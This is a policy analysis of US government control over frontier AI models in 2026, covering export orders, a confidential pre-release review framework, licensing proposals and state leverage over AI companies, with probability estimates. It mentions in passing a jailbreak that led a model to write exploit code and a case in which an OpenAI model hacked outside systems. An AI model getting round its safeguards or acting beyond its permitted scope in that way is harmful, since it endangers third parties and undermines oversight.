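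Licensing is the hardest control to judge. Licensing of atomic energy and drugs has lasted for generations since Congress wrote it into law, but both laws followed undisputed deaths. The cases here offer no good precedent for licensing AI models without a disaster, so an analyst should keep the prior probability of this near 10 percent until Congress or an agency starts drafting the requirement.

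## Access controls: the June 2026 export order against Anthropic

The June 12, 2026 export order against Anthropic was the first in which an American official told a company to restrict who could use an AI model. An observer relying on older access controls would have given it a 30 to 40 percent chance of becoming a lasting regime. The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days, but by mid-July officials were reportedly choosing who could first use new models from two companies. In October, one of those officials threatened to use the same power again.

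### From a company's list to a government's list

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Some federal agencies wanted to join, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks between the White House and the company over the terms.

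Officials soon wanted a say over the other members too. The White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports a practical reason for the objection, which was that officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The National Security Agency was among the 50 or so organisations already using Mythos, and more users might have slowed Mythos down for everyone.

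On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Fable 5, for the general public, with strong safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, and Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners only, with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

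Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic refused to pull back the model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no technical evidence against it in his order.

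### How a letter shut down two models worldwide

Exporters normally check a public list to see whether a product needs a licence. The Commerce Department can also privately notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. In a June 12 letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

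Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's own regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it found no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

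The letter was also new in treating the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights. It counted use of the model over the internet as an export. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a model on an American server, the weights stay in the United States and only the answer crosses the border. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June.

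Congress was already considering whether to give BIS power over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January by 369 votes to 22. The bill was still pending in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged its passage. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked the power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, the Senate sponsors claimed only that the 2018 act does not "explicitly address" remote access. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence against the June order, because BIS itself wrote them.

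### The customer lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to strike down the order. It argued that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The act exempts export decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies, so a challenger must show that officials exceeded their powers altogether.

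A week later the government withdrew the order. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims since, and courts often dismiss a case once the disputed measure is withdrawn, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills limited later presidents too. Because the Commerce Department withdrew the June order before a ruling, it can still claim the power to control access to a model, including another company's.

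### The trusted partners and the withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. It also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the model. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to receive access. In the spring the White House had opposed a list of about 120. The number of users had hardly changed, but the government now approved the list.

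Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 remained blocked for another four days.

On June 30 he told the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it reported that this blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic announced four commitments the same day:

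- to give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security,
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks,
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. But Lutnick had already cited the company's cooperation as a reason for easing the order, so an observer could reasonably see the commitments as made partly in exchange for the withdrawal. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners would receive Mythos 5.

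In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin adds that the government had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true, because a company can volunteer for a programme in which officials choose the users, though it might hesitate to decline after the June export order.

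### What an observer should have inferred

This table shows how an observer could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2028, the United States will have a lasting rule on who may use frontier models, one that would pass the consolidation test. The likelihood ratios are illustrative judgments, and each row updates the probability from the row above.

| Date | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
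|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | The order takes effect | Already in the prior | 30% |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the order | 1/3 | 13% |
| June 30 | Anthropic agrees to work with officials on releases | 2 | 22% |
| July 18 | Press reports that officials choose early users | 1.7 | 33% |
| Early December | No published control on models and no known order against another developer | 2/3 | 25% |

On June 12 the low end of the 30 to 40 percent range was appropriate, because the order covered one company and rested on no published rule. The order should not have raised the figure, since the prior already assumes a measure is in force. The motive was also unclear. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) lists explanations that include punishment of a disliked company, extreme caution about national security, and officials taking Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos at face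 value.

One good reason to expect broader public restrictions was that they often follow is-informed letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce sent Nvidia such a letter about its most advanced AI chips in August 2022 and published industry-wide controls about six weeks later. But in April 2025 it sent Nvidia another letter, about a weaker chip called the H20, and agreed in July to let sales resume. If Commerce had followed the 2022 pattern, it would have published a rule on models by the end of July 2026.

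The withdrawal is evidence against consolidation, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. This means the government would withdraw an order this quickly in 10 percent of cases in which a lasting regime was forming and 30 percent of cases in which none was. The evidence is no stronger than that because officials can abandon one instrument and keep the policy, as they did when they dropped the Diffusion Rule and kept the older chip controls. Here they gave up the licence requirement but reportedly kept control of the lists.

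For the July reports, the table starts with a ratio of 3 and reduces it for doubtful sources, as the CIA's replay of the Cuban missile crisis did. Two anonymous sources and an official denial might justify a reliability of 0.5, and raising 3 to that power gives about 1.7.

The ratio of 2 for Anthropic's commitments is the easiest to dispute. A company that had lost its best products would promise cooperation whether or not officials planned a lasting regime, and the July reports may describe the same arrangement, in which case the table counts it twice. Setting the ratio for the commitments to 1 lowers the December probability to 14 percent, so the evidence supports a range of roughly 14 to 25 percent. It would have been overconfident to announce a new regime on June 12 or its end on June 30.

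### Controls since July

Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force who is responsible for relations with the laboratories, agreed in an October interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan reports that Michael cited the June order as proof that the administration would act. His threat is evidence that officials still think they have this power, but weak evidence that they will use it, because they won't need to if the threat works.

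The next published control was the November chip rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they could not legally buy. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide such a service have 90 days to obtain a licence.

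The November rule controls the sale and movement of hardware, which export law plainly covers, while the June order depended on the much more doubtful claim that a foreigner's use of a model is an export. Both concern remote access, so an observer could easily mistake the rule for a permanent version of the June policy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the November rule narrows the agency's old advice on remote access without overturning it. BIS may have chosen to regulate hardware partly because its lawyers doubted the June theory, though this may simply have been the easier way to reach foreign data centres.

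The same rule removed the only published control category for model weights, a remnant of the Diffusion Rule. Officials had already promised in 2025 to drop the Diffusion Rule, so the removal is only mild evidence against a shift toward access control. Still, a government about to publish a general control on frontier models would have had some reason to keep the category and amend it.

### Seven indicators to watch

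Six of these indicators would raise the odds of lasting access control, and the last would lower them.

| Indicator | Source | Threshold | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published control on models | Federal Register | BIS adds a category covering AI models, or access to them, from any developer | A temporary category that officials will let expire |
| Remote-access law | Congressional records | The Senate passes a text that covers the use of models as well as rented chips | Sponsors wanted to stop China renting chips before the June order |
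| Order against another company | Company statements and stock-market filings | Commerce requires a licence for a model from a developer that has no open dispute with the government | A response to one theft or leak |
| Nationality checks | Providers' terms and sign-up pages | Two leading American developers require proof of nationality for general-purpose models | Fraud prevention or sanctions law |
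| Official control of partner lists | Company statements, court filings and testimony | Two developers confirm that officials refused or removed a partner | Officials had intelligence about that partner |
| Reversal of old advice | BIS's advisory opinions | BIS declares that remote use of a hosted model is an export | An update to match the chip rule |
| Court ruling against the power | Federal court records | A judge holds that remote use of a model is not an export | A narrow ruling that Congress soon reverses by statute |

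An order against another company would be the most informative of the six. If the chance of one within a year is 40 percent when a lasting regime is forming and 5 percent otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 8, and an order would raise the probability that a lasting regime is forming from 25 percent to about 73 percent. Requiring that the company have no dispute with the government excludes most of the cases that officials' dislike of one firm could explain.

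If BIS publishes a control on models, it might first use its holding category for newly controlled items, which Mayer Brown suggests as a possible next step. An entry there expires after a year unless officials renew it, so a renewal would be stronger evidence of lasting control than the original entry. Both signals would come late, because BIS decides on the policy before it publishes a control. Changes to the old advisory opinions might come earlier, and an observer can check for them in a few minutes each month.

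The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's remote-access bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A version limited to rented chips would give BIS a firmer basis for its November rule but leave the legality of the June order as doubtful as before. Passage of that version would therefore be evidence of policy on Chinese access to chips rather than of control over models.

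Nationality checks can help cause a shift in the regime as well as signal one. The June order was disruptive partly because Anthropic could obey it only by cutting off its American customers too. If providers could reliably identify foreigners, officials could repeat the order with much less disruption to Americans and would have less reason to withdraw it. Lawyers immediately began suggesting preparations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to evaluate whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Any careful law firm would give that advice after such an order, so the indicator should be triggered only when providers adopt the checks.

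The indicator also needs a first-hand source. In June 2026 some reports claimed that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 around June 18 or 19, and some of these added that it had done so with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 Suspended* (2026) withdrew the claim after finding nothing to support it, and Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22. An observer who relied on the early reports would have wrongly recorded the most important technical step towards lasting access control as having happened.

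By early December, official control of partner lists was the indicator closest to its threshold, but the evidence still came from anonymous sources. Publishing the government's voluntary testing framework could help, because Conner notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. On June 18, a group of members of Congress asked the Commerce Department which legal powers it had relied on, how it had evaluated the models and how it planned to treat others (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A detailed public reply would show whether officials regard the June order as a precedent.

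## Licensing: from a voluntary US framework to required approval

On May 21, 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order that would have required a 90-day government review of frontier models before release. He worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web. On June 2 he signed a narrower order that asks companies to submit their models voluntarily. By the end of June, officials had asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and critics on the left and right were arguing that the United States now licensed AI under another name.

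### Executive Order 14409

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review for models with advanced hacking ability. It works in four steps:

1. Agencies test models against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask officials whether a model it is still building would count as one.
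3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is optional for the developer. The order's 30-day access period ends when trusted partners get the model, although press accounts usually describe it as the 30 days before release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have exclusive access, so a company could comply fully and still keep a model from the public for months.

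Under one clause of the June 2 order, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves any powers that other laws give them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to issue an export order against Anthropic, which contradicted the spirit of the June 2 order but not its wording.

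The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that same month that the review periods and the tier of trusted partners could become something companies felt obliged to follow. But companies were cooperating before the order existed, so wide participation is poor evidence that anyone is forcing them to take part. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024.

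### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time an American government had made such a request before a launch, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios's source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" ability and denied that the administration was suddenly taking a stricter approach.

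OpenAI began the limited release on June 26. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI needed the government's consent or had only sent it a list of customers.

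Outsiders can also infer something about the secret threshold from the announcement. OpenAI judged that its flagship model, Sol, did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. On one test of writing exploits, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while using about a third as much output. If officials asked for the delay because of Sol's capabilities, their threshold is below OpenAI's highest risk level. But OpenAI held back two smaller models in the same series too, so outsiders can't tell which of the three caused concern.

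On July 8, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that officials had given OpenAI the "green light". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had run further tests, and OpenAI had kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

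Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) repeated the Axios story but could not verify it, so both headlines rest on one anonymous source. OpenAI is a better source, and it also said it had received a green light, according to Fortune (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which the company made many changes. The public got the models on July 9, 13 days after the partners.

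### A framework that only participants can read

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said they had met the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Even so, an official told Axios that the administration had no duty to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

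*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages of records, which told outsiders very little (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). By early November the administration was declining to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

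Outsiders also lost a source of information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the news reports on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). After such an instruction, the lack of a critical CAISI report on a new model is not evidence that CAISI found no problems with it.

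### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the United States has de facto licensing. Its argument needs four premises:

1. Officials can keep a model off the market.
2. Officials decide the conditions for release, including who gets a model early and when the public gets it.
3. Companies cannot safely refuse.
4. The same treatment applies to every comparable developer.

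The export order showed that officials can keep a model off the market, at least for 18 days. Protect Democracy argues that the framework has no legal authority, and a court might find that the export order has none either. But such a ruling would help a company only if it were willing to stay off the market or risk penalties while it waited and its competitors kept selling.

OpenAI's changes and Lutnick's wish to see the model "tested and approved" both support the premise that officials decide the conditions. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, points out that nobody, including the administration, knew what the requirements were. Such a system gives officials discretion without giving companies a standard to meet. This is arguably worse for companies than an ordinary licence, because they can't prepare an application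 that is certain to pass.

The premise that companies cannot refuse is the weakest of the four, because no frontier developer has openly tried to. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI probably did, but Axios's source said it had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI's explanation of its own decision is better evidence for the premise. It called the limited preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability", and said this kind of process should not become the default. That explanation suggests OpenAI did not feel free to launch broadly right away.

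The evidence that all developers face the same treatment is mixed. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the GPT-5.6 request that Washington had not singled out Anthropic. The evidence covers two companies, one of them on good terms with the administration. Open models appear to remain largely outside the framework, which would leave a large gap in any licensing system.

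The agreement among critics is narrower than it looks. Adam Conner wrote both the Center for American Progress analysis and a later one in the legal publication Lawfare, so those two count as one opinion. The Foundation for American Innovation reached the same view independently and from the other side of politics, but it relied on the same two events. The four premises fit what happened in June and July well, but they do not yet show that the next developer will also have to wait.

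### Observations that would settle it

The administration says it approves nothing, and most of the evidence so far is nearly as likely if that is true as if its critics are right. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| Observation | If companies need approval | If participation is voluntary | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agrees to hold back GPT-5.6 | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| The White House denies granting permission | 95% | 95% | 1 |
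| Officials keep the framework secret | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Within a year, a developer launches a covered model without review and suffers no penalty | 5% | 40% | 1/8 |
| Within a year, officials punish a developer for refusing review | 15% | 1% | 15 |

Only the events in the top three rows have happened. Together they multiply the odds of de facto licensing by about 2.2, so an observer who started at even odds would now be at about 69 percent. One open launch without review would lower that to about 22 percent.

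Even if companies need approval, punishment is unlikely, because those that expect to be punished for operating without it will comply. A licensing system that everyone obeys leaves nearly the same public record as a voluntary programme that everyone joins. An observer therefore learns most when a company with little to lose, such as one without government contracts, declines to take part.

The threshold is classified, so outsiders may not know whether a model that launched without review was covered. They can use a substitute, such as whether the developer reports hacking ability equal to that of GPT-5.6 or Mythos on the same public tests.

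### The EU and China

The European Union and China publish their rules, which makes it easier to see what approval looks like from outside.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't create a licensing system, because a developer can launch a model without the Commission's permission.

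China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion. In practice, regulators test the service and the company waits for them to accept the filing. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, spent more than five months in limited testing before it opened to everyone on August 31, 2023. Several competitors opened theirs the same day. A technical standard issued in 2024 required at least 90 percent of a random sample of 1,000 answers to be acceptable. By the end of that year, the internet regulator had listed 302 services that had completed the filing. Companies can still build models for research or internal use without filing.

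| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Yes | Yes | The executive order, but not the framework |
| Before a launch | Developer may go ahead | Provider of a public service waits | Developer may go ahead on paper, but OpenAI waited |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Published | Published | Unknown |
| Penalty for ignoring officials | Fines or withdrawal | Suspension of the service | None on paper, though the export order is a precedent |

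The Chinese case shows that a procedure's official name can be misleading. Observers could tell that "filing" meant approval because finished products waited to launch, rivals opened on the same day, and the regulator published a list of those that had passed. In the United States, only the waiting has been visible. Fable 5 returned on July 1 and GPT-5.6 opened eight days later, each after its own negotiations.

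### Congress before and after the elections

Congress could replace this uncertain arrangement with a law. The main proposals of 2026 differ in how close they come to licensing.

| Proposal | What it would do | Approval needed before release? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Require outside audits, incident reports and risk plans, with heavier duties for larger developers | None in the sponsors' summary |
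| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | No, officials would act against particular models |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Create a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block certain unsafe models | Not by default, but officials could stop a launch |

*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties support. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the kill switch bill followed a case in which an OpenAI model hacked outside systems.

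The Senate draft matters most because of who was negotiating it: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the committee that oversees the Commerce Department; and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model, and the law would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have, and they had published no text.

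If officials do nothing, a company that needs a licence has to wait, while a company subject only to a power to block can launch. The Senate draft would create a power to block, so it would resemble the EU's system more than China's. The difference could shrink in practice, since a developer that feared a block after spending heavily on a launch would ask officials for an assurance beforehand. The draft's four known elements (a covered class of models, tests, a ground for refusal and a route to court) are also most of what a licensing law would need.

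None of this had reached a vote of the full House or Senate by the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had received a House floor vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote in mid-September that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the difficulty partly to Trump's continuing opposition to regulation.

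The November elections changed the prospects but did not remove that obstacle. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that members of the new Congress want strict regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. On November 19, three House members from both parties announced the outline of a broader bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January expires and must be reintroduced.

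According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), the elections could bring both tougher oversight and a federal standard. Oversight is likely to come sooner, because committees can hold hearings and subpoena documents without the president's signature. Those hearings and subpoenas could make the voluntary framework public before Congress changes the law.

### How far to move the estimate

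The prior for lasting licensing of AI models was about 10 percent, based on earlier controls on other industries, and was meant to stay there until Congress or an agency began drafting a requirement. The Senate negotiations come close to meeting that condition. Suppose they are twice as likely if lasting licensing will exist by the end of 2028 as if it won't, and the GPT-5.6 request is one and a half times as likely. The president's opposition and the lack of floor votes lower the odds, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 3/4. The odds then rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, or 20 percent. An observer who thinks that a power to block has little to do with licensing would set the ratio for the Senate negotiations to 1, which gives an estimate of about 11 percent.

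This figure is much lower than the 69 percent for de facto licensing because the two figures are for different questions. Officials may well have controlled releases in the summer of 2026, but an unpublished framework can disappear when the people who run it leave.

### Seven indicators of licensing

Six of these indicators would raise the odds of licensing, and a launch without review would lower them. Observers can track the release delays, company disclosures, staff and budgets even if officials never publish the framework.

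| Indicator | Source | Threshold | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release delays | Launch announcements | Two more developers hold back a finished model and give government testing as the reason | Real safety faults that the tests found |
| Company disclosures | Stock-market filings | A developer states that it needs official consent to launch | Lawyers listing every conceivable risk |
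| Launch without review | Company statements and public test results | A developer releases a model as capable as Mythos without giving officials access, and no penalty follows in six months | Officials privately decided that the model was not covered |
| Staff who decide cases | Federal job notices | An agency recruits people to rule on releases, hear appeals or enforce refusals | A new process for settling disputes in a voluntary programme |
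| Budget | The president's annual budget request | A separate line for reviews before release, or fees that developers must pay | More money for voluntary testing |
| Terms of the framework | Court records, subpoenas or leaks | The text contains grounds for refusal or a penalty | An abandoned draft |
| Committee vote | Congressional records | A committee approves a bill that requires approval or lets officials block a launch | Bargaining over state AI laws, with little chance of passage |

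The framework's terms would be the most informative indicator. Finding a penalty in them might multiply the odds of licensing by ten. The staffing threshold excludes model testers and security specialists because the June order already told the federal personnel office to expand cybersecurity hiring. Fees are a better sign of licensing than extra agency funding, since an agency would struggle to charge a company for cooperating voluntarily.

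Release delays are the easiest indicator to follow, but they need careful dating. For each frontier model, an observer should record when the developer first gave access to officials, to partners and to the public. For GPT-5.6, the gap between partners and the public was 13 days. If later gaps cluster around one length at several companies, those companies are probably following a common rule. If the gaps always end soon after the developer fixes a fault it describes in public, ordinary caution is the better explanation.

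A committee vote is the indicator most likely to come with months of lead time, but whether it points to licensing depends on the bill. A vote for the FRONTIER Act's audits would be evidence of regulation, but it might lower the odds of licensing, because members who had just passed one AI law would feel less pressure to pass another. Officials can also act without Congress. The cancelled draft of May 2026 already includes a mandatory 90-day review, and the president could sign it within days if he changed his mind.

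## State control of AI companies: contract pressure, equity and takeover

A licensing office can block a model's release, but the owners still decide what to build and which customers to refuse. State control reaches those decisions too. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and officials tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. In June President Trump began talking about the government taking shares in AI companies.

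### Degrees of control

The US government has several ways to gain power over a private company:

| Instrument | American example | What officials gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful uses", 2026 | Freedom to use the product as they like |
| Exclusion from contracts | Anthropic, 2026 | Pressure on any company that needs the business |
| Compulsory order | General Motors, told to make ventilators in 2020 | Priority over other customers |
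| Minority shareholding | Intel, 2025 | A share of the profits |
| Golden share | U.S. Steel, 2025 | Vetoes and one director |
| Conservatorship | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, since 2008 | Power to run the company |

Some AI policy researchers expect the government to use more and more of these instruments as its worries about national security grow, a process they call soft nationalization. They sort the options into thirteen groups, from reporting rules to full acquisition. They think a complete takeover is unlikely because it would weaken competition, provoke lawsuits and disrupt companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, and because milder measures would give officials most of what they want.

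Critics reply that these reasons apply to ordinary industries, and that officials who feared AI would soon surpass people at nearly everything would probably find the money and legal authority to nationalise it. Proponents of the theory answer that politicians would take perhaps two to five years to become that worried, and would try milder measures in the meantime. If so, observers should see many small measures before a large one. But they may not get that warning, because in February Pentagon officials went from bargaining over contract language to threatening a compulsory order within one meeting.

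The instruments also don't form a single scale from weak to strong. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, but got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most questions. At U.S. Steel it has a golden share that lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants. In September 2025 the company reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after Lutnick threatened to use that veto. The government owns no stake in Anthropic, but the company estimated that the February measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

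A procurement ban can give officials more control over a company than a 10% stake. For each measure, an observer should ask which decisions it lets officials make and what the company would lose by refusing.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic barred the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's terms had always included these two limits, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the armed forces used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

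In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up two of its restrictions but dropped most of the others. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to agree by 5 p.m. on February 27. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

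The two threats contradicted each other. Hegseth would have had to call Claude essential to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies put national defence orders ahead of other work, but he had to call Claude dangerous to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It is also unclear whether the act could make a company rewrite its terms of use, because officials have mostly used it to get goods sooner.

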